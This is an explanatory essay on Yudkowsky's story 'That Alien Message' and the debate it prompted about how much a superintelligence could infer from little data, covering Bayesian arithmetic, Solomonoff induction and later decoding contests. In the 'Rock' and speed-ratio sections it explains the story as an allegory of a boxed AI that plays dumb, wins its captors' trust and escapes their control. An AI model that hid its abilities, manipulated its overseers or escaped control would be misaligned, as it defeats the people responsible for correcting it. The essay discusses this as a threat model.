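# Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" and the argument about how much a superintelligence could infer from little data

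## The story published in May 2008

*That Alien Message* is a short story with commentary about a civilization of very clever humans that receives a slow trickle of data from another universe. The civilization works out that universe's physics and the psychology of its inhabitants, then escapes the inhabitants' control. Eliezer Yudkowsky published it on 22 May 2008 to argue that humans extract little of what their observations contain, and that a mind that extracted more would be dangerous even to captors who told it almost nothing. Readers have disputed both claims ever since.

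Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller that argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

In 2008 Yudkowsky was posting almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. His posts that May moved from quantum mechanics to scientific method, especially how much a scientist can reasonably conclude before experiments settle a question. He founded the forum LessWrong in February 2009, and the posts moved there. The story has around 400 points from readers' votes on LessWrong, while the next most popular post from that month has 121. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included it in the part of the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* on science and rationality,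 changing little more than the punctuation. Alicorn expanded it into the story "Starwink" (2020), and Arthur Frost adapted it for an animated video in September 2024.

In *Einstein's Speed*, posted the day before the story, Yudkowsky argued that Einstein reached general relativity, the theory of gravity as curved spacetime, with almost no new data about gravity. The one available anomaly was an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used it only to check the finished theory. Einstein studied what the known laws of physics had in common and asked what a law of gravity with the same character would look like. Yudkowsky then imagined an alternate Earth where physicists needed decades of extra measurements to arrive at the same equations. Those physicists would insist that "not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence" could have found them sooner. He wrote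 the story to show what such a mind might do.

### Terms

*That Alien Message* is an intuition pump, a thought experiment meant to make a conclusion feel plausible without proving it. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. In Bayesian updating, a reasoner starts with a prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and then revises the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence.

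The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Yudkowsky's *Bayes' rule* (2016) finds the new odds by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the observation's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. Suppose a drawer holds nine coins, one of them with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin at random. The odds that it is the trick coin are 1 to 8. They flip it and get heads. The trick coin always lands heads and an ordinary coin does so half the time, so the odds double to 1 to 4. After three heads in a row the odds are 1 to 1, and after six they are 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

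Each of those heads was one bit of evidence, which means it doubled the odds of one hypothesis against its rivals. People who reason this way like to count in bits because taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition, as Zack_M_Davis notes in *Amount of Evidence*, a LessWrong reference page. Twenty bits raise a one-in-a-million hypothesis to roughly even odds.

A bit of data is a binary digit, which is different from a bit of evidence. A digit that was equally likely under every hypothesis is not evidence for one over another.

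### Seven grids

The story takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale. Potential Einsteins are one in a thousand there, and schools teach calculus in sixth grade. One night some of the stars begin to change, one at a time and 1.005 seconds apart, each getting brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, so someone must have timed the light from each to reach Earth in step, and telescopes in high orbit confirm that the changes look less synchronized away from Earth. Nobody finds a pattern in the choice of stars, but the sequence of brighter and dimmer changes can be read as binary digits.

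Most people in the story call the changes in the stars a message. Some careful thinkers object that this assumes too much about the cause, since anyone able to alter stars this way could have signalled with a big flashlight instead.

The sequence is highly redundant. Twelve of the first 16 bits are bright. When analysts lay the second 32 bits under the first 32, only 7 positions differ, and the third 32 bits differ from the second 32 in 9 positions. Two random sets of 32 bits would differ in about 16.

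The coin arithmetic shows how much the analysts have learned by then. One hypothesis is that the bits are fair coin tosses, and the other is that each bit has a three-in-four chance of matching the one 32 places earlier. The first 96 bits allow 64 comparisons, and 48 of them are matches. Each match multiplies the odds for repetition by 1.5 and each mismatch halves them, so the odds become 1.5⁴⁸ ÷ 2¹⁶, or roughly 4,300 to 1. That is about 12 bits of evidence after a minute and a half of watching. This figure is somewhat too high, because nobody had singled out 32 beforehand. Spreading the prior over 32 possible spacings subtracts five bits and leaves seven. So the sequence isn't a tightly compressed code, in which every digit would be hard to predict from the others.

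After about five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the message starts approximately repeating itself. The first 16,384 bits divide into 512 groups of 32. Adjacent groups are similar, and so are groups 512 apart. A picture sent row by row, with 512 points per row and 32 bits per point, would produce this pattern, because each point resembles its neighbour to the side, which arrives next, and its neighbour below, which arrives one row later. The 32 bits fall naturally into four sets of eight, so people guess that the senders see in four primary colours.

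The guess is only partly right. In an ordinary picture, the difference between two points should depend on the distance between them, √(h² + v²) for a horizontal distance h and a vertical distance v, and not on direction. Here, fewer bits change on average from side to side than from top to bottom. The colours also affect how neighbouring points depend on each other, in ways they would not if they were only surface colour.

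The stars stop after about 49 days, having transmitted 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. The bits form one grid, which is a complete picture.

After years of analysis, two theories remain. The first is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three of the dimensions behave differently from the other two (Yudkowsky writes this as "3+2"). The second is that the grid is the starting state of a cellular automaton, a lattice of cells that all update together by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. People run the candidate automata on the largest computers they have but get no intelligible results.

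A weakness of both theories is that their inventors had already seen the whole grid. A model with enough adjustable parts can fit any four million bits after the fact, and everyone in the story assumes that the elaborate models fitted to the full sequence are worthless. So they find brilliant students who have never looked at the data, show them only the first 32 of the 256 rows, and see whether their models can predict the other 224. The students reinvent the 3+2-dimensional theory and the automaton theory, and never come up with anything better.

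Ten years after the First Grid, the stars start flickering again. Within 128 bits, about two minutes, the automaton theory fails because the new picture looks nothing like the next state of any of the leading automata. The picture does fit small movements of objects in the 3+2-dimensional space. A group of physicists isolates itself with the first 32 rows of the Second Grid, as the students did, and writes down equations it finds elegant. These also do well on the remaining 224 rows and become the favourite, though they are too incomplete to describe a whole universe.

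Two pictures are enough to work out how fast things are moving, but it takes a third to see whether they are speeding up. The Third Grid therefore forces a major revision of the equations, though the theory survives. A fourth picture would show changes in the acceleration itself, but these turn out not to matter. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Grids look almost exactly as the physicists expect. By then, the millions of new bits of data arriving contain hardly any evidence about the basic laws.

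Seventy years have now passed. In an aside, Yudkowsky says that the hardware melts whenever these humans try to build a powerful AI, and admits that he needs this to keep flesh-and-blood people in the story for so long. He then interrupts the story to give its moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. Here he also makes his best-known claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, and replies to people who point to a theoretical limit on inference.

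### "Rock"

The story resumes millennia later, with the grids still arriving. Some of the objects in them are evidently alive, because they push other objects around with tentacles and use other tentacles to make signs. The humans realize the creatures are trying to teach them the word "rock".

The senders have therefore badly underestimated their audience, and are probably not very bright themselves. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such slow-witted creatures could have built a technological civilization, and settle on asexual evolution with occasional exchanges of genes and brain contents. Physicists conclude that the aliens' universe allows far more powerful computers than the humans' universe does, and that the humans' universe is almost certainly a simulation running on one. Humanity decides not to look for bugs in the simulation, for fear of switching itself off.

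Humanity decides to talk its way out, and to play dumb until then so that the aliens don't notice their mistake. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to signal back. Most people spend that time frozen, while a crew of nine cloned geniuses keeps watch, one generation after another. Once the humans can answer, they win the aliens' trust and a connection to the aliens' network. They read a handful of alien physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens who ran them did. With the help of an unwitting alien, they then obtain their own machinery in the outside world, and the aliens never suspect anything.

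### The speed ratio

Yudkowsky says the whole affair takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans. If an alien day has 24 hours, the humans live about 6 × 10¹⁰ times faster, and one alien second is about 1,900 years for them. The other durations in the story convert as follows.

| Event | Human time | Alien time |
|---|---|---|
| One change in a star | 1.005 seconds | 17 trillionths of a second |
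| One grid | 49 days | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Gap between grids | 10 years | 5 milliseconds |
| The first seven grids | 70 years | 36 milliseconds |
| Wait until the humans can reply | 1 million years | 9 minutes |
| Gaining trust and network access | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| Whole story | 500 million years | 3 days |

For the aliens, the grids are video at a little under 200 frames a second. The humans work out the basic physics in less time than a blink, and they have watched about nine minutes of video by the time they are allowed to reply. Learning and persuasion together take well under an hour of the three days. The humans presumably spend nearly all the rest waiting for physical events at the aliens' pace, which they cannot speed up until they have their own machines.

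Yudkowsky's humans are both smarter and vastly faster than the aliens, and he credits their victory to both advantages. But a civilization that can spend ten years on each frame might learn a great deal from it without any unusual talent for inference, so the story doesn't show how much of the humans' success comes from better inference and how much from having longer to think. One commenter who liked the story called the time gap "completely unrealistic" and warned others not to update their beliefs based on a work of fiction.

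The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us, the people who built it, keep it in a box and are patiently teaching it to say "rock". This is the reverse of what a reader first assumes, and Yudkowsky never says it explicitly. It surprised several early readers; one asked in the comments whether the Earth people were collectively the AI, and another confirmed it.

The story reminded two early readers of Stanisław Lem's 1968 novel *His Master's Voice*, which has the opposite outcome. As Ćirković describes the novel in *Voice of the (SF) Master* (2021), scientists study a repeating neutrino signal from space, mostly fail to decode it, and cannot even rule out a natural cause.

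## The argument about evidence and its first critics

The moral of *That Alien Message* is partly a reply to people who say there is a theoretical limit on how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees that the limit exists, but argues that it should not reassure anyone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To pick the right hypothesis out of a large set, a reasoner needs a certain number of bits of evidence, and a larger set takes more.
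2. A bit of data can supply only so much evidence, so finite data can narrow the set only so far.
3. A reasoner who reached that limit would check the data against every computable hypothesis and give more weight to the simpler ones.
4. Human science does nothing of the kind. Einstein fell far short of the limit, and so does the civilization in the story.
5. So the existence of a limit is no reason to think that a smarter mind would stop anywhere near where humans do.

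Yudkowsky's comparison is a supernova, whose power output also has a bound, though a flame-retardant jumpsuit still won't help.

This conclusion is narrower than the story around it. It removes one reason for expecting a superintelligence to make only inferences on a human scale. It doesn't settle how close a physical machine could get to the limit, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know. He would like to say that no mind will ever come remotely close, and he would bet on it, but not at very extreme odds.

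### Einstein as a benchmark

The first step of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). If there are 100 million possible theories, a reasoner needs about 27 bits of evidence to give the right one better than even odds. A test that a wrong theory passes one time in a million supplies only about 20 bits, so about a hundred wrong theories would also pass. A hunch requires just as much evidence, because the brain that produces it also has to get its information somewhere.

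Yudkowsky's essay "Einstein's Arrogance" defends a remark of Einstein's. In 1919, when Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test general relativity during a solar eclipse, a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the results went against him. "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord," he said. "The theory is correct." Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out the right equations, or he could not have written them down. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to think of the theory but too little to be confident in it. To use an invented figure, if the theory took 29.3 bits of evidence to find, his reading in physics probably supplied more than 29.5.

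Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe in their theories and most are wrong, so Einstein could have just been lucky. Luck can certainly explain part of his success. If a thousand physicists each guess a different theory, the group can make up for about 10 bits of missing evidence, and people remember only the one who guessed right. Yudkowsky acknowledged this bias in *Einstein's Speed*, but replied that the space of theories is too large for pure chance and that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. He also guessed that at least six thousand potential Einsteins are alive today. Six thousand random guesses would account for less than 13 of the 27 bits.

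*Einstein's Speed* also claims, with less support from the history, that Einstein got through years of armchair reasoning without any mistake that needed new experimental evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that Einstein spent 1913 to 1915 on a detour. Einstein had wanted equations that keep the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance. He then convinced himself that such equations could not work, using what physicists call the hole argument, and settled for others. According to Aaronson, one of the main reasons Einstein returned to general covariance was that the substitute equations gave a drift in Mercury's orbit that was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and added that Einstein "wasn't even close to being a Bayesian superintelligence".

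In *How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (1984), the historian of physics John Norton reconstructed the detour from a notebook Einstein kept in Zurich. He showed that Einstein came very close to the right equations in the winter of 1912–13 but rejected them, partly because he wrongly thought they failed to reproduce Newtonian gravity in weak fields. The theory Einstein published instead gave Mercury a drift of 18 arcseconds per century, while astronomers measured about 43. He had known about that shortfall since 1913, so it was not enough by itself to make him abandon the theory. In a letter of November 1915, he listed it as one of three reasons for doing so, along with the theory's failure to handle rotation and a flaw in his derivation.

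Another commenter on *Einstein's Speed* added that Einstein's first prediction for the bending of starlight was also wrong, and that a series of accidents kept expeditions from testing it before he corrected the calculation.

Einstein had nearly everything he needed in early 1913 and took almost three more years, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that even the best human reasoners waste evidence. But he is a weaker example for another part of Yudkowsky's case, that someone can get from scanty data to an exact law by thought alone. Einstein narrowed an enormous space of theories to a few, and then an astronomical measurement helped him choose among them.

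Einstein's data were not that scanty, either. He had little new data about gravity, but Yudkowsky himself counts the known laws of physics as Einstein's evidence, and those laws summarized centuries of observation. Einstein also knew that Newton's law of gravity was very nearly right and that gravitational and inertial mass are equal.

### The three limits

*That Alien Message* acknowledges three limits on inference. One more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message cannot convey more information than its compressed version. And a bit carries no information about anything it has zero correlation with.

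To see where the half comes from, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. With probability p the bit is a 1, and the reasoner throws out the other hypotheses, which hold 1 − p. With probability 1 − p the bit is a 0, and the reasoner throws out p. The expected share eliminated is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

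which is largest at p = ½, where it equals one half. At p = 0.9 it is only 0.18. A single bit can do much better than half if it is a surprise: at p = 0.9, a 0 wipes out 90% of the probability, but this happens one time in ten.

A reader named Brian asked how much more data you need if someone else eliminates twice as many hypotheses as you do from each bit. Yudkowsky answered that you need twice as much. This is nearly right when both shares are small, but a reasoner who eliminates a quarter per bit needs about 2.4 times as much data as one who eliminates half. The writer Gwern later worked out examples in the thread but attached them to the wrong totals (20 bits against 49 is the answer for a million hypotheses, and Gwern gave it for a billion). For a billion hypotheses, the correct figures are these:

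| Share eliminated per bit | Bits needed | Time at the story's bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 30 | 30 seconds |
| 1/4 | 73 | 73 seconds |
| 1/100 | 2,062 | 35 minutes |
| 1/1,000 | 20,713 | 5.8 hours |

One grid has more than four million bits. Even the reasoner in the bottom row, who is hundreds of times worse than the ideal, would find the right hypothesis within the first 0.5% of them, so the halving limit doesn't hold anyone back here. Real reasoners struggle because many of the bits are redundant or irrelevant to the question, and because they don't start with a list of a billion hypotheses that includes the right one.

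Redundancy reduces the information each digit of the message provides. In the opening, three binary digits in four match the digit 32 places earlier. Someone who knows this pattern learns on average at most 0.81 bits from each new digit, since −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81. Longer patterns lower the figure further.

The correlation in Yudkowsky's limit is "across the probable worlds you imagine", so it depends on the reasoner's prior. Strictly, the limit requires statistical independence, not just zero correlation. A number that is equally likely to be 1, 0 or −1 has zero correlation with its own square, yet it determines the square completely.

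The limit also prevents inferences only about facts that are exactly independent of the data. Yudkowsky imagines a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those containing an Earth where the stars flicker in the observed order. Any feature of the message that correlates even slightly with something about the senders, including the choice of stars, then gives information about them, though it might be extremely little. A clue that is 1% more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival provides 0.014 bits of evidence, so it takes about 70 independent clues like it to make one bit.

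### Solomonoff induction

*That Alien Message* gives Solomonoff induction as the limit on how much can be inferred from data. Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an uncomputable ideal of prediction that weighs every computer program consistent with the data and favours short ones.

If the input to a general-purpose computer is chosen by coin tosses, the chance that the first n tosses spell out a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. Solomonoff used this chance as the program's prior weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a theory that takes 20 more bits to write down than its rival starts with odds of about a million to one against it. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. As data come in, the reasoner discards every program whose output disagrees with them. The probability that the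 next bit is 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting a 1.

If the shortest program that produces the data is K bits long, a reasoner using this procedure makes at most K mistakes, no matter how long the data continue. That program starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ and always survives. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the surviving weight was behind the wrong answer, and the reasoner discards it. After K wrong votes, the remaining weight is at most 2⁻ᴷ and all of it belongs to the true program, so the reasoner makes no more mistakes.

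Solomonoff proved a more general result in 1978, for processes that involve chance. At each step, compare the probability that the reasoner gives to a 1 with the true probability, and square the difference. The expected total of these squares, over an infinite sequence, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K,

where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Random noise does no harm to this guarantee. If a bit really is a fair coin toss, a reasoner who gives it a probability of one half has no error.

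If K is 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes, or less than a page of plain text), the total squared error is at most 3,466. Spread over the 4,194,304 bits of one grid, that is about 0.0008 per bit, so the reasoner's probabilities are typically within 3 percentage points of the true ones. The limit of 3,466 applies to the total error over that grid and every later one.

But 10,000 bits may be far too few. Yudkowsky says that the physics of our universe "is not that complicated in an absolute sense", and the laws might well fit. A program that outputs the grid also needs the initial conditions, meaning where everything was at the start, and a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that links the laws of a world to the data an observer receives. Here the bridge rule must specify where the camera is, how it turns light into numbers and in what order it sends them. If all of this takes more than about 3 million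 bits, the guarantee is worthless for the First Grid, because a reasoner who answered "one half" every time would do at least as well as the bound guarantees. Later grids need fewer additional bits, since they mostly show the same objects through the same camera.

The bound also doesn't determine when the errors happen. Two programs can agree on the first six grids and disagree on the seventh, so a small total number of errors doesn't mean that the reasoner has the right laws by the third frame. And the bound applies only to prediction. Programs that describe quite different worlds can produce the same data forever, in which case no amount of data will separate them. This problem, which philosophers call underdetermination, matters for the story because the humans need to know things about the aliens that the early pictures don't show.

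Finally, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. The reasoner would have to know which programs will eventually print another bit and which will run forever without printing one, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide questions of this kind.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, has the same problem. It predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that run for at most t steps. It needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps for each decision. If l is 300 bits, about the length of 40 characters of text, 2ˡ is around 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

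Yudkowsky was happy to leave Solomonoff induction as a formalism because, taken literally, it would simulate every computable sentient being, which "scarcely seems ethical".

### The comment thread

Several early readers thought the story gave its humans too much to start with. Caledonian2 argued that people can analyse the message only because they grew up with sensory data far richer than anything in it, and that an uploaded Einstein shown one frame per decade would go mad. Another reader complained that the humans already have their own physics and that the aliens' world looks like a modified version of it, so the story does not explain how an AI without a world of experience could infer anything from a couple of frames.

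*That Alien Message* partly answers this. Yudkowsky says that minds who had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat picture would still have invented vector spaces and projections, and that people who had never seen a billiard ball accelerate would have invented calculus for other purposes. A mind can therefore get hypotheses from mathematics alone, but that doesn't explain why it would favour the right ones.

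A commenter defended the story in another way, arguing that an AI with read-only internet access would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so the comparison roughly holds. That seems right about the danger, but such an AI is no longer working from little data. In a September 2024 response to the animated version of *That Alien Message*, the writer titotal made the related objection that the story's humans have a whole universe of computing power and can run real experiments, while an AI has whatever computers its owners provide.

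Nick raised the problem of correlation. He doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since the video seemed equally likely to come from any number of alien species. In reply, Marcello spent five minutes listing what the video might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the composition of the planet, the structure of the camera, the colours its makers see, and that they see at all instead of using sonar.

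Caledonian answered that Marcello was assuming the AI already knew about planets, minerals and optics. Marcello replied that the AI could in principle try every possible body of background knowledge and keep whichever explained the video best. He admitted that nobody has the computing power for this, but thought intelligent minds can find shortcuts through searches that look impossible. A much later commenter noted that a camera recording only red, green and blue discards most of the spectrum, and that the picture might be too coarse to show air resistance.

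Nick conceded that the items on the list would narrow the possibilities somewhat, but he thought they "radically underdetermine manipulation strategies", since oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision on a planet of a given size could still have all sorts of minds. This is the best of the early objections, because Nick could accept everything Yudkowsky says about limits and still argue that the fact the captive most needs may be nearly independent of the data it has. Polymeron later replied that he doubted the correlation was literally zero, but agreed that an AI would have to ask people questions before it could manipulate them. In the story, too, the humans learn to persuade the aliens only after watching them for millennia and then talking to them.

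One reader argued that the story treats pieces of information as independent, when most observations of a world largely repeat one another. ESRogs replied that the story already assumes this, since its physicists learn almost nothing new after the Third Grid. Another reader thought that the story undermined its own moral, because the humans get the laws of physics from three frames and then learn little more than the word "rock" from the next hundred thousand. ESRogs is right about the physics. The humans learn more slowly about the aliens because the frames contain less evidence about them.

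A later critic said that the whole argument depends on the assumption that the universe is computable. To minds that can only compute, an uncomputable universe would look like one with computable rules and some true randomness. Such a universe might even have a rule to do the opposite of whatever those minds predict. The commenter moridinamael answered that our universe is computable to the accuracy that current science requires.

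There is also a mathematical reply. If a predictor's loss is measured in bits of surprise, Solomonoff induction's loss on any sequence is at most about K bits greater than that of any given computable predictor, where K is the length of that predictor's program. An uncomputable universe could contain things that a superintelligence could not discover, but human physicists could not discover them either.

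The objection about computing time is stronger. JoshuaZ noted that calculating consistent probabilities is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in the worst cases. CronoDAS explained that quantum computers can cut a brute-force search of 2ⁿ steps only to about the square root of that number, which still grows exponentially. Another reader, cousin_it, objected to the plot on similar grounds: if the aliens' physics allows much more powerful computers than the humans have, the humans should be unable to simulate the aliens' proteins or make efficient inferences about their universe. The commenter amit replied that the proteins needn't use all that extra power, and that we make good inferences about our own universe even though it permits computers far better than ours. Inferring physics may not be one of the worst cases, but NP-hardness does mean that a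 mind can have enough data to settle a question and still be unable to work out the answer.

In the original thread, Will Pearson asked for a proof of concept. He suggested giving AIXItl, or Jürgen Schmidhuber's program-searching system OOPS, a picture of a bent blade of grass or three frames of a falling ball. He thought Yudkowsky's reasoning implied that general relativity should come out as the most probable theory, though Yudkowsky had claimed only that it would be under consideration, perhaps as less probable than Newton's theory. Pearson expected nothing like modern physics to come out, but promised to run the test on any AI he built and, if it passed, to stop work until someone had solved the problem of making AI friendly.

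Yudkowsky replied that if an AI can play this game, either you have already solved that problem or "humans are dead flesh walking". He called it expensive experimental evidence.

That is a reason not to build a superintelligence to test the claim, but, as Pearson pointed out, it hardly applies to small programs. He wanted to see how powerful limited versions of Solomonoff induction are, which doesn't require a full AI, and asked whether Yudkowsky had also told people to stop experimenting with universal search programs. He also doubted that favouring simple programs is always wise, because other minds are complicated and a reasoner with this bias could spend a long time believing that humans are simpler than they are. Nobody in the thread answered either point.

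## Attempts to test the claim, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 the LessWrong user DragonGod rejected the idea that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from one frame of a falling apple, calling it "somewhere between deeply magical and utter nonsense". Yudkowsky had claimed less than that, and DragonGod corrected the post after a commenter quoted the original passage. By then the commenters had moved on to a testable question about how much anyone can learn from a file of unknown origin when the file is all they have.

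### Structure and meaning

The commenter faul_sname thought inferring physics from a single photograph would be "barely superhuman". In an uncompressed photograph, the numbers almost repeat at a fixed interval, which gives the picture's width, just as the analysts in the story find a width of 512. Guessing that the picture is a projection of solid objects then requires geometry but no physics. A simple ray tracer, a program that draws a scene by following rays of light, fits in 35 lines of code. "A red sphere above a green plane, lit from one side" is probably a shorter description of the picture than one of a flat red disc with complicated shading.

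Another commenter replied that there are far too many possible formats. If each pixel takes 64 bits, there are 1,953 ways to divide them among three colour channels, 39,711 among four and 595,665 among five, even before considering headers or compression. Someone else put the shortest ray tracers at about 64 bytes. A computer that checked one program per nanosecond for every atom in the universe would cover only programs of up to about 45 bytes in 100 billion years.

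Both calculations are right about blind search, but people who decode files try plausible formats first. They would leave a possible but odd format, such as one that gives red two bits and green 54, until last.

The critic's better argument was about what the data means. Suppose a file contains 1,209,600 bytes of pressure readings from a spacecraft. It might hold one-byte readings from one sensor, or alternating readings from two, or 241,920 records with four bytes for the time and one for the pressure. The pressure might be in kilopascals, in pounds per square inch or in raw sensor counts that can't be interpreted without a calibration table. People who reverse-engineer formats normally settle such questions by interacting with the software. They change one setting, save the file and see which bytes differ, or they alter a byte and read the error message. Collecting more files often doesn't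 help, because the same interpretations can fit those too.

In physics, a reasoner who doesn't know whether distances are in metres or some alien unit can still find that an acceleration is constant, or that a force falls with the square of the distance. Not knowing the units matters more when the reasoner has to know what something is for, or what its makers want. The critic also conceded that people can decode a message designed for strangers while making very few assumptions, and doubted only that this extends to arbitrary files.

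### Decoding contests

Later that month, another user posted a binary file with a cover story about a friend at NASA and gave LessWrong readers two weeks to work out what had produced it, which they did in two days.

The file held 2,095 numbers that a short program had generated from a queue beginning 1.3, 2.1, −0.5. At each step the program reads the next two numbers, a and b. If both have absolute values below 2, it removes both and adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a to the end of the queue. Otherwise it removes only a and adds a/2. The first two steps add 0.65 and 1.05, and the third, with a = −0.5 and b = 0.65, adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

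The commenter gjm found that the bytes made sense as 64-bit floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, because every value then lay between −4 and 4.2. gjm also noticed that some numbers were immediately followed by their negatives. Another user, harfe, noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one, worked out the rest of the rule and posted a program that reproduced the file exactly.

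The organiser took this as evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy. The number format was standard, and the file recorded everything the program did, whereas a real observer gets a few measurements of a much larger system. The solvers also knew from the start that a short program existed.

The quick solution prompted a much harder sequel, *Challenge*. Its script is about as short as harfe's and uses only whole-number arithmetic, logic and arrays, but takes nearly ten minutes to run. Its author wrote "I'd be shocked if anyone solved this one", and none of the replies offers a solution. The sequel is harder because a program that runs for that long can leave nearly all of its intermediate results out of its output, whereas each number in the first file depends on one or two earlier numbers in the same file. Program length does not explain the difference, since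 Solomonoff induction would give two programs of similar length similar prior weights.

The critic of decoding also made a file meant to resemble the output of an alien camera. It had check bits mixed in with the data, pixels that each recorded a single colour, and added noise. A solver nevertheless recovered the picture and the exact range of the noise from the file. The critic admitted that a design mistake had left the picture recognizable even to someone who read the file with the wrong number of bits per byte. To identify the object, a bismuth crystal, the solver went outside the file and used an online image search, which turned up the stock photo.

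This file also tested faul_sname's prediction that the best way to compress such data would be to model the scene and then correct the errors. The best custom program contained no model of a crystal. It got the picture data down to 712,439 bytes, hardly better than the 713,248 bytes that a general-purpose compressor managed on the same data in tidier form. But the solver estimated that the noise alone needed about 465,000 bytes, and knowing about crystals doesn't help compress noise. The solver thought that with dozens of photographs from different angles, a three-dimensional model might start to save more bytes than it took to store.

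A much larger experiment began on 24 May 2023, when a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message to Earth. The artist Daniela de Paulis had devised the message with a few collaborators for a project called A Sign in Space. According to Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?*, volunteers started with 4.8 gigabytes of radio data. They knew when the signal would arrive, and they found an unusually large packet by comparing the signal with the spacecraft's earlier transmissions. The packet contained an 8.2-kilobyte picture of white dots in five clusters.

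ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the picture. Working out what the dots showed took a year. People tried star maps, Morse code and a system for counting from one to five. On 7 June 2024 de Paulis received the solution from Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States who had run simulations for days on end. They had found that the message involved movement and led to a diagram of five amino acids. What the senders might have meant by the amino acids is still an open question. De Paulis told ESA that the solution interested her less than watching people look for meaning.

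The Chaffins could recognize their answer because chemists already knew what amino acids look like. A reader from a universe with different chemistry could have reached the same diagram and seen only lines and dots. Even shared knowledge isn't always enough. The astronomer Frank Drake showed colleagues the 1,679 binary digits that became the Arecibo message, which astronomers broadcast into space in 1974. Scientific American reports that none of his colleagues could interpret the digits.

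Yudkowsky argues that humans use evidence badly, so the slow cases, such as a puzzle that defeats thousands of people for a year, fit his thesis quite well. The successes are more informative because they show that the data were sufficient for somebody with the right background knowledge.

### Three frames of an apple

Yudkowsky claims in *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence watching video of a falling apple would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the favourite. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

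As with the grids, it takes a third frame to reveal an acceleration. If the apple's distances below some fixed point are y₀, y₁ and y₂, in frames separated by a time Δt, the acceleration is

(y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀) / Δt².

At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about 5.4 mm between the first and second frames and 16.3 mm between the second and third. A decent webcam can detect the 10.9 mm difference. Three frames are enough to calculate the acceleration but not to show that it is constant, because some parabola passes through any three points. Checking that from the apple's position requires a fourth frame.

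General relativity predicts almost exactly the same fall as Newton's theory. Near the Earth's surface, the two differ by less than one part in a billion, which changes the 10.9 mm by about 10⁻¹¹ metres. If each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, that is about a hundred-millionth of a pixel.

The two theories therefore give the frames the same probability, so Bayesian updating leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the odds started at a thousand to one in favor of Newton's theory over general relativity, they are still a thousand to one after three frames, and would be after three thousand. The frames can make both theories more probable than one in which apples hover. Whether the mind is then considering general relativity depends on how much prior probability it gave the theory and how many hypotheses it can track.

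### The physicist's rebuttal

In April 2023 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long attack on the passage. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravitation near the top of the list of hypotheses, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal acknowledges other readings but argues that what matters is whether the mind learns something it can use from the frames, since a monkey at a typewriter could write down the right equation.

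titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach it a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, while some marks vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. A mind could infer from this that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

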